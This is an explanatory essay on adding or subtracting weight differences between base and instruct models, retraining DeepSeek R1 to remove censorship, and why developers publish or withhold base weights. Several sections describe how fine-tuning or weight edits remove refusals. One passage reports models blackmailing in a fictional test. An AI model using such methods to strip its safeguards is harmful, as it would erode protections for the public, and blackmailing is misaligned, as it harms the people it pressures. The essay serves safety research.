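The first parameter keeps the developer's change and the second keeps the fine-tuner's. The two changes to the third have opposite signs, and only half of the developer's change remains. If that parameter helped the model refuse, the resulting model would refuse less often, whether or not the fine-tuner wanted that.

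Changes to different parameters can interfere too, because a network multiplies the weights of successive layers. Suppose a signal passes through two weights of 1, and each difference raises one of them by 2%. The signal grows by 4.04% (1.02 × 1.02 = 1.0404), almost exactly the 4% we get by adding the two effects. If each weight rose by 50%, the signal would grow by 125% instead of 100%.

The sum should therefore work best when both changes are small and affect different behaviour. The two models must also share an origin. *Enemray* (2026), which used the sum to teach an instruct model Hassaniya, an Arabic dialect, assumes that the instruct model descends from the base and arranges its parameters the same way. It also multiplies the language update by 0.7 and leaves optimising that number to later work. Without the base weights, a fine-tuner can't compute the sum exactly, though approximate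 reconstructions of a withheld base exist.

Post-training usually changes the weights very little. In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided the sum of the absolute differences between base and instruct weights by the sum of the absolute values of both sets of weights. This ratio averaged 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B and stayed below 0.03 for the other pairs; in the invented example it is 0.023. But even small weight changes can alter behaviour substantially. The 0.016 includes everything that separates Meta's assistant from a text predictor, so the ratio is weak evidence that another update won't disturb the assistant's refusals.

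### Skills and refusals in the same difference

The best evidence about what the instruct-minus-base difference contains comes from an early experiment that added it to another model. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to build a Chinese assistant without repeating Meta's post-training in Chinese. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference between Meta's chat model and its base. They also tried SFT on about 80,000 Chinese examples written by GPT-4, with and without the added difference, and applied the same pretraining and SFT directly to Meta's chat model. GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 general questions from 0 to 10, and GPT-3.5 judged whether answers to sensitive prompts were unsafe.

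| Model, after Chinese pretraining | Helpfulness | Unsafe answers, insults | Unsafe answers, crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base with SFT | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Meta's chat model with SFT | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| Base plus the difference | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Base with SFT, plus the difference | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% |

Adding the difference produced a more helpful assistant than training Meta's chat model directly, probably because direct training erased some of the chat model's conversational ability. Adding the difference also transferred Meta's safety training, so a fine-tuner who wanted only the helpfulness would have got the refusals too.

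Using less of the difference doesn't separate skills from values. The team also tested another group's Chinese version of Llama. With the full difference and no SFT, it scored 7.07 for helpfulness and gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of the prompts about insults. With half the difference, helpfulness fell to 4.61 and the unsafe share rose to 47.5%. If the model had already gone through SFT, half the difference was enough for both helpfulness and safety.

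With the full difference, this second model also answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese and often replied in English, so some of its good safety score may come from behaving like Meta's English assistant. Halving the difference raised the share of Chinese answers to 99.9%. Post-training had apparently strengthened the habit of answering in English along with the skills and refusals, and that habit interfered with answering in Chinese.

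### Training the base for the instruct model's benefit

Wu and colleagues used the same sum for a different purpose. They found that instruct models often got worse when trained further, so they trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the instruct model. They used 2,000 high-quality examples and tested the results on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, programming, knowledge and reasoning.

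They also looked at why direct training went badly. The instruct version of Qwen3 8B began with a 22.6% higher loss on the examples than the base, and its first gradient was 3.25 times as large. The instruct model had already learned its own way of answering, which the examples contradicted. Training the base avoided these large early corrections.

Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, later tested Shadow-FT on competition mathematics and found it less reliable. They trained on 2,000 worked solutions and compared direct training, Shadow-FT and their own method, GIFT. The two studies used different tests, so only scores within a row are comparable.

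| Study and instruct model | Untouched | Trained directly | Shadow-FT | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Qwen3 4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 | |
| Wu, Qwen3 14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 | |
| Wu, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 | |
| Ruan, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Ruan, Qwen2.5 7B | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

Shadow-FT beat direct training in every row of results, but in Ruan's tests it scored below the unmodified instruct model at all six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Adding an update from the base model can evidently make an instruct model worse even when the two models' weights are very similar.

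GIFT also trains the base and adds the update to the instruct model, but it uses the instruct model to decide how much each token of the training examples should count:

loss = Σ qₜ · (−log pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability the base model being trained gives to token t, and qₜ is the probability the untouched instruct model gives to it. GIFT concentrates training on tokens that are already plausible under the instruct model. In ordinary training of Llama 3.1 8B, tokens that were unlikely under the instruct model accounted for 79.7% of the loss, compared with 29.6% under GIFT.

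This weighting should make GIFT poor at changing values. Suppose an instruct model refuses a question 99% of the time, and the new examples answer it. The first token of a helpful answer would have a weight of about 0.01, so training would hardly change how often the model refuses. Someone who wants to keep the developer's dispositions might welcome that, but nobody has tested whether this happens. Ruan and colleagues checked only task scores, general knowledge and instruction-following, and Wu's comparisons don't measure refusals or values either.

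### What happens when the update contains a value

One successor, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), did measure values. The researchers trained models on invented documents, such as news articles and company reports, that described an AI with one of four traits: concern for animal welfare, unwarranted optimism, cheating on programming tests or self-promotion. They trained one copy of each instruct model directly. For another copy, they trained the base model and added the resulting update to the instruct model, which they call grafting.

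They measured how strongly the trait showed in answers to 200 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. To check for damage, they had the models repeatedly choose between two items from a list of 500. They used these choices to estimate P, the probability that a model prefers one item to the other, then averaged |2P − 1| over the pairs and scaled the result to 100. A score of 0 means the model is equally likely to choose either item in every pair, and 100 means it always chooses the same one.

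| Model | Strength of the trait | Firmness of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, untouched | 24.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, trained directly | 60.9 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, grafted | 53.6 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untouched | 27.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained directly | 74.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 42.5 | 73.3 |

Grafting did less damage than direct training to unrelated preferences and to the models' judgments about what is real. Qwen gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before any training, 25% after grafting and 55% after direct training. But grafting also produced a weaker trait, especially in Llama, so some of its advantage could come from making a smaller change.

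A separate experiment with false facts suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Nutter and colleagues stopped the direct training of Qwen once it believed the facts about as strongly as the grafted model did. The directly trained model's preferences scored 33.1 for firmness, while the grafted model's scored 60.1, close to the original model's 65.3.

The update apparently has to come from a checkpoint that precedes post-training. Using Olmo 3 32B, the team trained the animal-welfare trait into the base and several later checkpoints, then added each update to the final Instruct model. The update from the base left the firmness of the model's preferences intact (63.4, compared with 61.3 originally). Updates from the SFT, preference-trained and final checkpoints lowered it to between 31.9 and 44.2. Skills may be less sensitive to the starting point. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026)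 found that updates learned through distillation on Qwen3 4B's Instruct and Thinking versions could be added to other post-trained variants about as effectively as an update learned on the base.

Values taught through conversations were much harder to graft than values taught through documents. In a test of emergent misalignment, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on conversations containing bad medical advice. Direct training made 15.0% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. The grafted update made 0.13% misaligned at normal strength, and about as many as direct training at triple strength. They think the update fits the instruct weights poorly because it was learned on different weights. A fine-tuner who teaches a base model new values in chat format may therefore see few of them after adding the update to the instruct model.

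Grafted values can also be stronger than the same values learned in the usual order. Cho and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about good AI conduct before its post-training. In a fictional test that tempts a model to blackmail someone, it did so 32.5% of the time after SFT and RL, compared with 45% for a model that hadn't seen the documents. When Nutter and colleagues added the documents' effect to that second model after its post-training, the rate fell to 0.2%. The grafted effect was stronger because post-training had removed much of the documents' effect from the first model.

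All of these experiments add values to an instruct model. The sum still includes the difference made by the developer's own post-training, so the experiments don't show how to remove the model's existing values. Nutter and colleagues tested refusals with XSTest but left the results out of their capability averages.

### Merging to bring refusals back

Some fine-tuners have the opposite problem: they trained an instruct model on harmless data and accidentally weakened its refusals. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, restored them by averaging the weights from before and after the training:

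merged = (1 − λ) · instruct + λ · tuned = instruct + λ · (tuned − instruct)

The second form shows that merging only shrinks the fine-tuner's change. With λ = 0.5, every parameter moves half as far from the developer's release as it did in fine-tuning.

The largest effect came after training Llama 3 8B Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors. The share of harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests rose from 1.22% to 38.85%, and merging brought it down to 4.06%. Training had raised the medical task score from 0.52 to 0.57, and it stayed there after merging. Merging also reduced harmful answers after training on reasoning, programming and tool use, without lowering the task scores.

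This method does not fully separate skill from harm, since task performance and harmful answers both rose as λ increased. At a λ of around 0.5 or 0.6, the model had most of the task gain and few of the harmful answers, perhaps because breaking a refusal takes a larger change than learning the style of a medical reply. The medical score measured how closely answers resembled reference answers, so it could have missed a loss of medical knowledge. Two more elaborate merging methods also kept the task score but left harmful answers at about 24%.

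Merging a fine-tuned model with the original instruct model brings back whatever else was in the instruct model's weights. Farn and colleagues warn that it can restore hidden biases as well as safety. *Soro* (2026), about a Tajik chatbot built on Google's Gemma 3, found that the best mixture was roughly 80% Soro and 20% Gemma's instruct release, which helped recover general skills. A fine-tuner who merges the models this way can't regain Gemma's skills without also mixing in its refusals and manner.

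### Retraining DeepSeek R1

A more direct approach is to retrain the finished model only on the questions where the fine-tuner objects to its answers. Two companies did this with DeepSeek R1 in early 2025. R1's political censorship is in the published weights, so it persists when people run the model on their own computers.

*R1dacted* calls this "local censorship", meaning refusals or distortions specific to one developer's model, as opposed to the "global" kind that nearly all developers share, such as refusing to help with weapons. On the censored prompts, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave either a stock answer praising China's position (97.3% of the time) or an explicit refusal. Such a recognisable pattern is probably easier to train away than an outlook that affects many ordinary answers.

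Perplexity's *R1 1776* was the first of the two models. The search company said it couldn't use R1's reasoning without first reducing the model's bias and censorship, eWeek reported. Few details of the training are available. TAAFT's *R1 1776*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, mentions about 300 censored topics and 40,000 user prompts, and dates the release to 18 February 2025. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages, using human and AI judges, and described it as fully uncensored. It also reported that the model matched the original in mathematics and reasoning.

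The second model, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, released in April 2025, was meant to refuse more harmful requests as well as to remove the political censorship. Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples in many languages on topics where people had reported bias, and 110,000 examples about safety and declining requests. It answered 99.3% of 3,300 prompts in 11 languages that R1 had blocked. R1 1776 answered the same share, but MAI-DS-R1's answers were more relevant. (The model card's summary labels this figure "blocked", although the metric counts unblocked answers.) MAI-DS-R1 gave fewer harmful answers than R1 or R1 1776 on 320 requests from HarmBench, and its general reasoning was about as good as R1's.

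Microsoft's result suggests that different kinds of refusal can be changed separately. One training run made the model more willing to discuss Chinese politics and less willing to help with harmful requests. Testing both matters because lists of politically sensitive prompts often include harmful requests. *R1dacted* found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, because many of them asked for something dangerous. A model that answered every prompt in that set might have lost its safety refusals along with its censorship.

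According to the Azure catalogue entry, Microsoft trained *MAI-DS-R1* on reasoning and answers that R1 had generated. This may have helped preserve R1's skills, since models change less when they train on text similar to their own output. It could also have preserved subtler political leanings, which a test for blocked answers wouldn't detect.

### Checks on the two models

Most of these results come from the companies that made the models, but Microsoft also tested a competitor's model, Perplexity's R1 1776, and found that it had become significantly worse at school mathematics in Chinese. Perplexity had reported no loss of mathematical ability. Both could be right about their own tests, but training against answers about China could plausibly make a model worse at mathematics in Chinese, and a test in English would miss this.

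An independent study raised a more serious doubt about Perplexity's model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, could greatly change what the model censored. It concluded that this undermines claims to have removed the censorship. Many people run large models only in quantised form, so they may not get the behaviour the developer tested.

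Rounding could have this effect if retraining made many small changes. For example, if retraining moved a weight from 0.200 to 0.206 and quantisation then rounded it to the nearest 0.02, the weight would return to 0.200. The study doesn't establish that this happened in R1 1776. If it did, retraining would have suppressed the censorship without removing what produced it.

Outside tests of Microsoft's model would be useful for the same reason, though few people now use it through hosted services. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page shows that no provider on that marketplace has served it since 12 December 2025. The weights can still be downloaded.

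### How separable skills and values have proved

A fine-tuner can usually change a disposition that is easy to describe and test. Perplexity and Microsoft could list the topics R1 censored, collect thousands of questions about them and check the new answers. Nous Research's Arete-27B likewise lost nearly all of its Chinese state framing and none of its measured skill as an agent. People can also weaken refusals by editing a model's weights. A leaning such as Gemma's preference for communal words over words about personal success is harder to isolate, because it isn't tied to a list of forbidden questions and may affect advice on almost anything.

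Some dispositions also help make an assistant useful. A good medical assistant has to notice when a question is dangerous and say so, and removing every such warning would make its advice worse. The changes made in post-training aren't labeled as skills or values, and Huang's experiment with half the difference shows how closely the two can be tied. Retraining avoids this problem only where the fine-tuner can supply better answers.

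The evidence that skills survive is also much stronger than the evidence that values are gone. Developers can run dozens of standard tests of mathematics and programming, but they usually test values with a few hundred or a few thousand prompts on the subject they trained the model on. On that evidence, R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 are R1 with different answers on certain topics. Both probably retain the rest of DeepSeek's post-training, including any untested value leanings.

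## Why do some developers publish base weights and others withhold them?

Developers who publish base weights usually want others to study or build on them. Those who publish only a post-trained model rarely explain why, though Microsoft has mentioned safety. Withholding the base model may spare a company some embarrassment, but it does little to stop misuse when anyone can download the instruct release and train away its refusals. It also rules out some research and forces fine-tuners to start from the developer's finished assistant.

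### Which models come with base weights

The release of base weights varies between developers, and even within one company's model family. Model sizes in the table are total parameter counts, in millions (M), billions (B) or trillions (T).

| Model | Released | Base weights published? |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B), Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | early 2025 | No |
| Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) | March 2025 | Yes, at every size |
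| Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B, and 30B) | April 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen3 (32B and 235B) | April 2025 | No |
| Kimi K2 (1T) | July 2025 | Yes |
| GLM-4.5 (355B), GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | July 2025 | Yes |
| gpt-oss (21B and 117B) | August 2025 | No |
| Qwen3-Next (80B) | September 2025 | No |
| Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | November 2025 | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | December 2025 | Yes |
| Trinity Large (400B) | January 2026 | Yes, from two stages |
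| Qwen3.5 (9B) | early 2026 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | early 2026 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (284B), V4-Pro (1.6T) | April 2026 | Yes |
| Inkling (975B), Inkling-Small (276B) | from July 2026 | None listed |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 2026 | No |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (552B) | September 2026 | Unclear |
| Mistral Large 4 (1T) | October 2026 | Unclear |
| Olmicro (275M to 2.7B) | November 2026 | Yes |
| Prelude (9B) | December 2026 | Yes, before the instruct version |

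DeepSeek reported test scores for a base version of V4.1-Flash, according to AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a copy of the model card. But the checkpoints in vLLM's guide to running the model, also titled *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, are the launch release and an October update. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral released a model that had gone through three extra weeks of RL, along with a quantised copy. Some developers in the table have newer models, such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and may have decided differently about those.

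Model size doesn't explain why some developers withhold base weights. DeepSeek offers them for both V4 models. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026), so hardly anyone can run it at home. Alibaba withheld the base weights of its 27B and 32B models, which many people can run at home.

### Reasons for publishing

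Several developers publish base weights to help researchers. Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five base models, with intermediate checkpoints. Wiggers (2026) explains in *Introducing Olmicro* that training models of several sizes with one recipe gives researchers a controlled way to study how models learn. Researchers have used Pythia, a similar set from 2023, to investigate how models memorise text and develop new abilities. For example, to find when a model memorised a passage, they can compare checkpoints saved before and after the passage appeared in the training data. An instruct release contains only the end result of pretraining, altered by further training.

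Arcee AI had a similar reason for releasing TrueBase, a checkpoint of Trinity Large taken before the model was trained on any instruction data. It wanted researchers to see what a model learns from pretraining alone. Few academic groups could have made such a checkpoint themselves, since Arcee AI spent about $20 million on the whole project, which produced four models in six months.

OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released its base model *Prelude 9B* before the instruct version was ready. It also published the training data, code and logs. On the download page, the consortium warns that the model is not yet instruction-tuned or safety-aligned. The training data cover 36 languages, including all the official EU languages. A group that wants an Estonian assistant can therefore start without an English-speaking persona that might interfere, as Meta's did in the Chinese version of Llama.

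Other developers emphasise customisation. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, offers Qwen3.5-9B-Base mainly for fine-tuning and research. The model had about 430,000 downloads in one month, so there is clearly demand, although one user or automated system can account for many downloads.

Meta released Llama 2 in both base and chat versions, and its 2023 paper on the model explained why it had not heavily filtered toxic text from the pretraining data. A model that has read hate speech can be better at detecting it, and aggressive filters can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. Meta also thought that a model trained on this data would need fewer examples to learn safe behaviour in post-training. It warned that developers should deploy Llama 2 only after significant safety tuning.

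On this view, the upstream developer makes a broadly useful base model, and whoever builds a product from it adds the safety measures. This suits a moderation company training a hate-speech detector, which doesn't need an assistant that refuses to repeat insults. But it is demanding for a small company making a public chatbot, which would have to do all of the safety training itself.

### What developers say about withholding

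In the Hugging Face discussion *Base model*, a user named mrfakename asked whether Microsoft planned to release the base version of Phi-4. A Microsoft representative replied that safety guidelines made this difficult: "Since it is not post trained, it can say unwanted things." The representative added that there were no final plans but the team was trying. When mrfakename asked the same about Phi-4-mini in another discussion, *base model*, Microsoft answered that it had no plan to release one and closed the discussion without giving a reason.

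The worry has some basis. In Han and Takahashi's audit, the raw base version of Llama 3.2 1B was much less safe than Meta's instruct release. But "unwanted things" could mean anything from swearing to instructions for making a weapon. A warning like OpenEuroLLM's is probably enough for swearing. If the base model contains information on how to make a weapon, so does the instruct version.

Another participant in the Phi-4 discussion doubted that the model had a real base version. Phi's training relies heavily on synthetic text, and this user suspected that any version would behave somewhat like an instruct model. If so, the base model might produce less unwanted output than Microsoft feared, but outsiders can't test this without the weights.

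Alibaba has received many more requests. The discussion page for Qwen3-32B on Hugging Face has six threads asking for the base model, opened over about half a year. In the main thread, a user asked the Qwen team whether the missing base model was an oversight. Other users seconded the request or asked for news, but nobody gave a reason or a release date. When someone asked the team for both the 32B and 235B base models, the only reply came from an unidentified user, who told them to be patient.

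The same thing happened with Qwen3-Next. In *No base model*, ricardo-rei asked for the base version, and another user pointed out that Alibaba was already advertising it. According to the model's description, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Base did better than Qwen3-32B-Base for a tenth of the training cost. Alibaba had published neither model, so outsiders couldn't check the comparison.

In 2026, users asked Qwen for a base version of Qwen3.8-27B. One person replied that the base model was Qwen3.5-27B-Base, then found that Alibaba had never published that either. Nous Research therefore couldn't have started Arete-27B from matching base weights.

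OpenAI published gpt-oss only in post-trained form. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the post-training but gives no reason for withholding the base weights. OpenAI used RL methods similar to those behind its commercial models and says that, as a result, gpt-oss has a similar personality to the models in ChatGPT. Everyone who fine-tunes gpt-oss starts with that personality.

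Thinking Machines also hasn't explained why it didn't release base weights for Inkling. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists two checkpoints, which differ only in numerical precision. Soon after the release, the same user who had asked for Qwen3-32B's base weights asked for Inkling's on its Hugging Face page and had no answer ten hours later.

Thinking Machines argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and that open weights let others inspect and revise those choices. Others can do this only partly with Inkling because they don't have its base weights. They can measure the finished model's leanings and train against them, but they can't tell which came from pretraining and which from post-training.

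### Possible reasons that nobody has confirmed

Competition is one plausible motive for withholding base weights. According to Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025), Alibaba put only two Qwen3 models, the 32B and the 235B, through its full post-training and trained the smaller ones by distillation. Those two are also the only ones whose bases it didn't publish. Alibaba may have wanted to prevent other companies from post-training the same weights and overtaking its best assistants, as Prime Intellect later did to Z.ai with INTELLECT-3. But Alibaba has never given this reason, and DeepSeek published the base of its flagship V4-Pro despite the same risk.

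A developer may also withhold base weights to avoid the work of testing another checkpoint, documenting it and answering questions from people who mistake it for a chatbot. Even in the thread requesting Qwen3-32B's base, one user asked whether the existing model was base or instruct. Interconnects adds that developers probably design their pretraining around their own post-training, without much thought for outsiders. A company that sees its base checkpoint as an unfinished component may not expect it to be very useful to anyone else.

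Microsoft's answer could reflect concern for its reputation as well as for safety. A screenshot of a racist answer from a Microsoft model would look bad even if the model was a base checkpoint released with a warning. Withholding the base reduces this risk, because most people who try a model never fine-tune it and will only see how the published version behaves. People who want an offensive model can still easily find one elsewhere, but it won't be associated with Microsoft.

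### Does withholding a base prevent misuse?

If a company has already published an instruct model that refuses to help with weapons, publishing the base too saves someone who wants that help, at most, the work of fine-tuning the instruct model to comply. They could also download a copy that someone else has already changed. The fine-tuning often takes very little work. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a few training steps removed most of the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

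A base checkpoint is also less useful to a criminal in some ways. It follows instructions less reliably, and post-training improves many of the skills needed for crimes such as cyberattacks. Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41% during the three weeks of extra RL that Stanciuc describes. An attacker would usually prefer the post-trained model with its refusals removed.

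Alibaba's decision to withhold the base of Qwen3.5-27B, for example, didn't stop Empero AI from making the uncensored Qwythos out of the post-trained model.

OpenAI warns that once weights are public, determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals or make them more harmful, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or withdraw access. Thinking Machines writes that refusals can't be treated as "a durable safeguard" in an open-weight model. Both companies therefore modified their own models as an attacker might before publishing them.

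OpenAI fine-tuned two versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to be as capable as possible in biological and chemical weapons and the other in cyberattacks. It used its own training tools, which are better than those most attackers have. Neither version reached the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability, and an internal safety group reviewed the work. OpenAI also ran the biology tests on other open models. On most of the tests, at least one of these models came close to the specially trained gpt-oss without any such training.

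Thinking Machines trained variants of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. Removing the refusals didn't reveal much greater capability, and the variants remained comparable to open models already available to download. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous knowledge and cyber skills, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage.

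Tests like these protect the public better than withholding a base does, because their designers assume that the refusals will disappear. A company should publish instruct weights only if the model is safe enough without refusals, and in that case publishing the base too should add little risk. This reasoning depends on a fine-tuned instruct model being able to do anything harmful that the base can. That is likely for most tasks, but neither company reports testing it.

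The tests also have limits. Both companies judged their models partly by comparison with what was already available, so each release can raise the baseline slightly and make the next one easier to justify. Thinking Machines expects the balance to change as its models get closer to the frontier. Attackers also have unlimited time to try fine-tuning methods and tools that didn't exist when the company ran its tests, because nobody can recall released weights.

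### An approximate base for gpt-oss

Less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Jack Morris, a researcher at Meta and doctoral student at Cornell Tech, published gpt-oss-20b-base. The idea, according to VentureBeat (2025), was that if post-training leaves most of a model's pretrained knowledge in place, a small correction to the weights might restore the earlier behaviour. Morris trained such a correction on ordinary web text.

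This took four days on eight GPUs, or fewer than 800 GPU-hours, compared with the more than 200,000 OpenAI used to train the original 20B model. The new model continues text freely instead of reasoning step by step, and it answers some prompts that gpt-oss refuses.

It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. Publishers sue AI companies over copied text, so avoiding such lawsuits may be another motive for withholding base weights. But Morris's tests were short, and OpenAI has never given this as a reason.

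The result is not OpenAI's original checkpoint, and Morris doesn't claim that it is. Morris says the work recovered the base model's distribution "with some error". The model should give roughly the same next-token probabilities as the original, but its weights may differ.

Let B be the weights of OpenAI's base model and P the changes from post-training, so the published model is B + P. Morris added a correction C, which makes the new model B + P + C. This equals B only if C is exactly −P, which is unlikely because C affects only a small part of the network, while post-training usually changes weights throughout it.

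This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the new model in the weight arithmetic that fine-tuners do with real base checkpoints. Subtracting the true base from OpenAI's release would give P, but subtracting Morris's model gives something else:

(B + P) − (B + P + C) = −C

That is Morris's correction with its sign reversed. It contains no separate information about what OpenAI did, so adding it to another model wouldn't transfer the behavior of OpenAI's assistant.

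The new model also retains some assistant behavior. When a prompt labels the speakers as a human and an assistant, it sometimes answers like a polite chatbot. This isn't conclusive, because many genuine base models do the same. A clearer sign is that it can still work through reasoning tasks with OpenAI's original chat template, though somewhat less well than before.

Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how close the reconstruction is, because that would require the original. Morris planned to try the method next on instruct models such as Qwen's. Alibaba has published both the base and instruct checkpoints for several Qwen models, so researchers could compare a reconstructed base with the real one.

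The missing Qwen3-32B base led to a similar workaround. In the thread asking Qwen to release that base, a user quoted another team that had trained the instruct model further on multilingual text. The team wanted to restore a "pre-training style" model, without the language habits from Alibaba's SFT, before adding its own training. However, a model can lose a recognisable style and keep other dispositions. Conmy's student model, for example, kept Gemma's distress but not its name. Someone who uses a reconstructed base to avoid an upstream developer's values should test it for those values first.

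### What researchers lose

The user who asked Qwen for the two missing Qwen3 bases wanted to reproduce Alibaba's published scores, check scaling laws and fine-tune for subjects other than mathematics and code, such as novels. Scaling laws describe how performance changes with a model's size and training data, and researchers test them by using smaller models to predict the results of larger ones. Qwen3's published dense bases, in which every parameter is active for every token, range from 0.6B to 14B parameters, a factor of about 23. The missing 32B base would raise that factor to about 53, and as the largest dense model it would have been the hardest to predict and so the best test.

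Withholding base weights also limits research on inherited values. Christian and colleagues could show that Llama and Gemma differed before post-training because both families have published pretrained versions. Nobody can repeat that test on gpt-oss, because OpenAI released it only after training it to resemble ChatGPT. If gpt-oss turned out to prefer freedom to love, researchers couldn't tell whether the preference came from its pretraining data or from post-training.

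Fine-tuners also lose practical methods that depend on the base weights, such as SafeLoRA and grafting.

Developers also benefit from this kind of research. Thinking Machines credits open weights for much of what researchers know about the weakness of refusals, including the refusal direction and shallow alignment. Researchers could have learned some of this from instruct releases alone, but Qi and colleagues needed base models for comparison when they studied shallow alignment.

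### Hosted fine-tuning as a middle course

A developer that doesn't want to publish weights can still let other people train them. With hosted fine-tuning, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and customers send their own data and training instructions. Thinking Machines sells a hosted service called Tinker that also lets customers choose the loss function and write their own training loop. The company can monitor what customers do, keep safeguards in place and cut off anyone who misuses the model.

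Thinking Machines presents monitored fine-tuning as a stage between letting people query a model and publishing its weights. A release could begin with a few trusted users, widen to monitored public access and fine-tuning, and end with open weights if the evidence supports it. Each stage would also give people time to prepare. For example, defenders could use early access to find and fix security holes before attackers got the same model. The company hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

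The essay is about whole models, but the same approach would work for base checkpoints. OpenAI could let customers fine-tune the gpt-oss base on its servers without publishing it. This would suit a fine-tuner who wants an assistant without ChatGPT's personality. It would also address Microsoft's worry, because the public would never use the base directly.

Fine-tuners would give up much control in return. They couldn't run their model offline, and they would lose it if the company closed the service. They also couldn't subtract one checkpoint from another or examine activations unless the company allowed it. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted safety researchers full access to the weights, but a novelist or a small university group might not qualify.

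Monitoring can't catch everything either. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used harmless data to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning. A company that only screens customers' data for harmful examples would miss this, so it also needs to test the fine-tuned models. Thinking Machines accepts that fine-tuning access allows more serious misuse than a chat interface does, but considers it less risky than open weights because the company can still intervene.

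### Filtering dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also leave dangerous information out of the pretraining data, which protects both base and instruct releases. Refusal training makes a model less likely to reveal what it has learned, but fine-tuning can reverse that. An attacker can recover much less from a model that never learned the information.

The chance that a model gives useful help with a weapon is roughly the chance that it complies multiplied by the chance that it knows enough. The table uses invented numbers. The instruct release complies 2% of the time, the base model 60%, and a version with its refusals removed 100%. An unfiltered model knows enough for 50% of requests, and a filtered one for 5%.

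| Chance of useful help (invented numbers) | Instruct release | Base | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pretraining | 1% | 30% | 50% |
| Filtered pretraining | 0.1% | 3% | 5% |

If the company withholds the unfiltered model's base weights, the middle column no longer applies, but the last one still does, because anyone can make that version from the instruct release. Filtering reduces the risk in every column.

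*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) is the best-known test of this approach. The researchers filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without lowering their scores on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering withstood this more than ten times as well as existing post-training safeguards.

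Filtering still has large gaps. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Thinking Machines, which is interested in the method, adds that a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge by reasoning, and that dangerous knowledge may overlap too much with ordinary technical knowledge to be removed cleanly. A much larger model than the ones in the study would presumably be better at working out what was removed.

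The method also works better against some dangers than others. Thinking Machines argues that much of biology depends on specific experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and that a model learns these from particular documents. Computer security seems harder to separate from ordinary programming. Stanciuc reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 79% on a test of finding, reproducing and patching bugs in real software. Defenders need all three skills, and the first two are most of what an attacker needs.

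OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss in a similar way, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially about biosecurity. The gpt-oss base checkpoint would therefore have had this protection too, which weakens the safety case for withholding it. However, OpenAI tested the finished model, which combined filtering and post-training, so the results don't show how much the filtering contributed.

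Meta's case for lightly filtered data is compatible with this kind of filter. Meta wanted to keep toxic text so that models could recognise it, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed a narrow body of technical knowledge that a hate-speech detector doesn't need. But a filter for weapons knowledge wouldn't address Microsoft's concern about Phi-4, because a base model that knows nothing about pathogens can still insult people.
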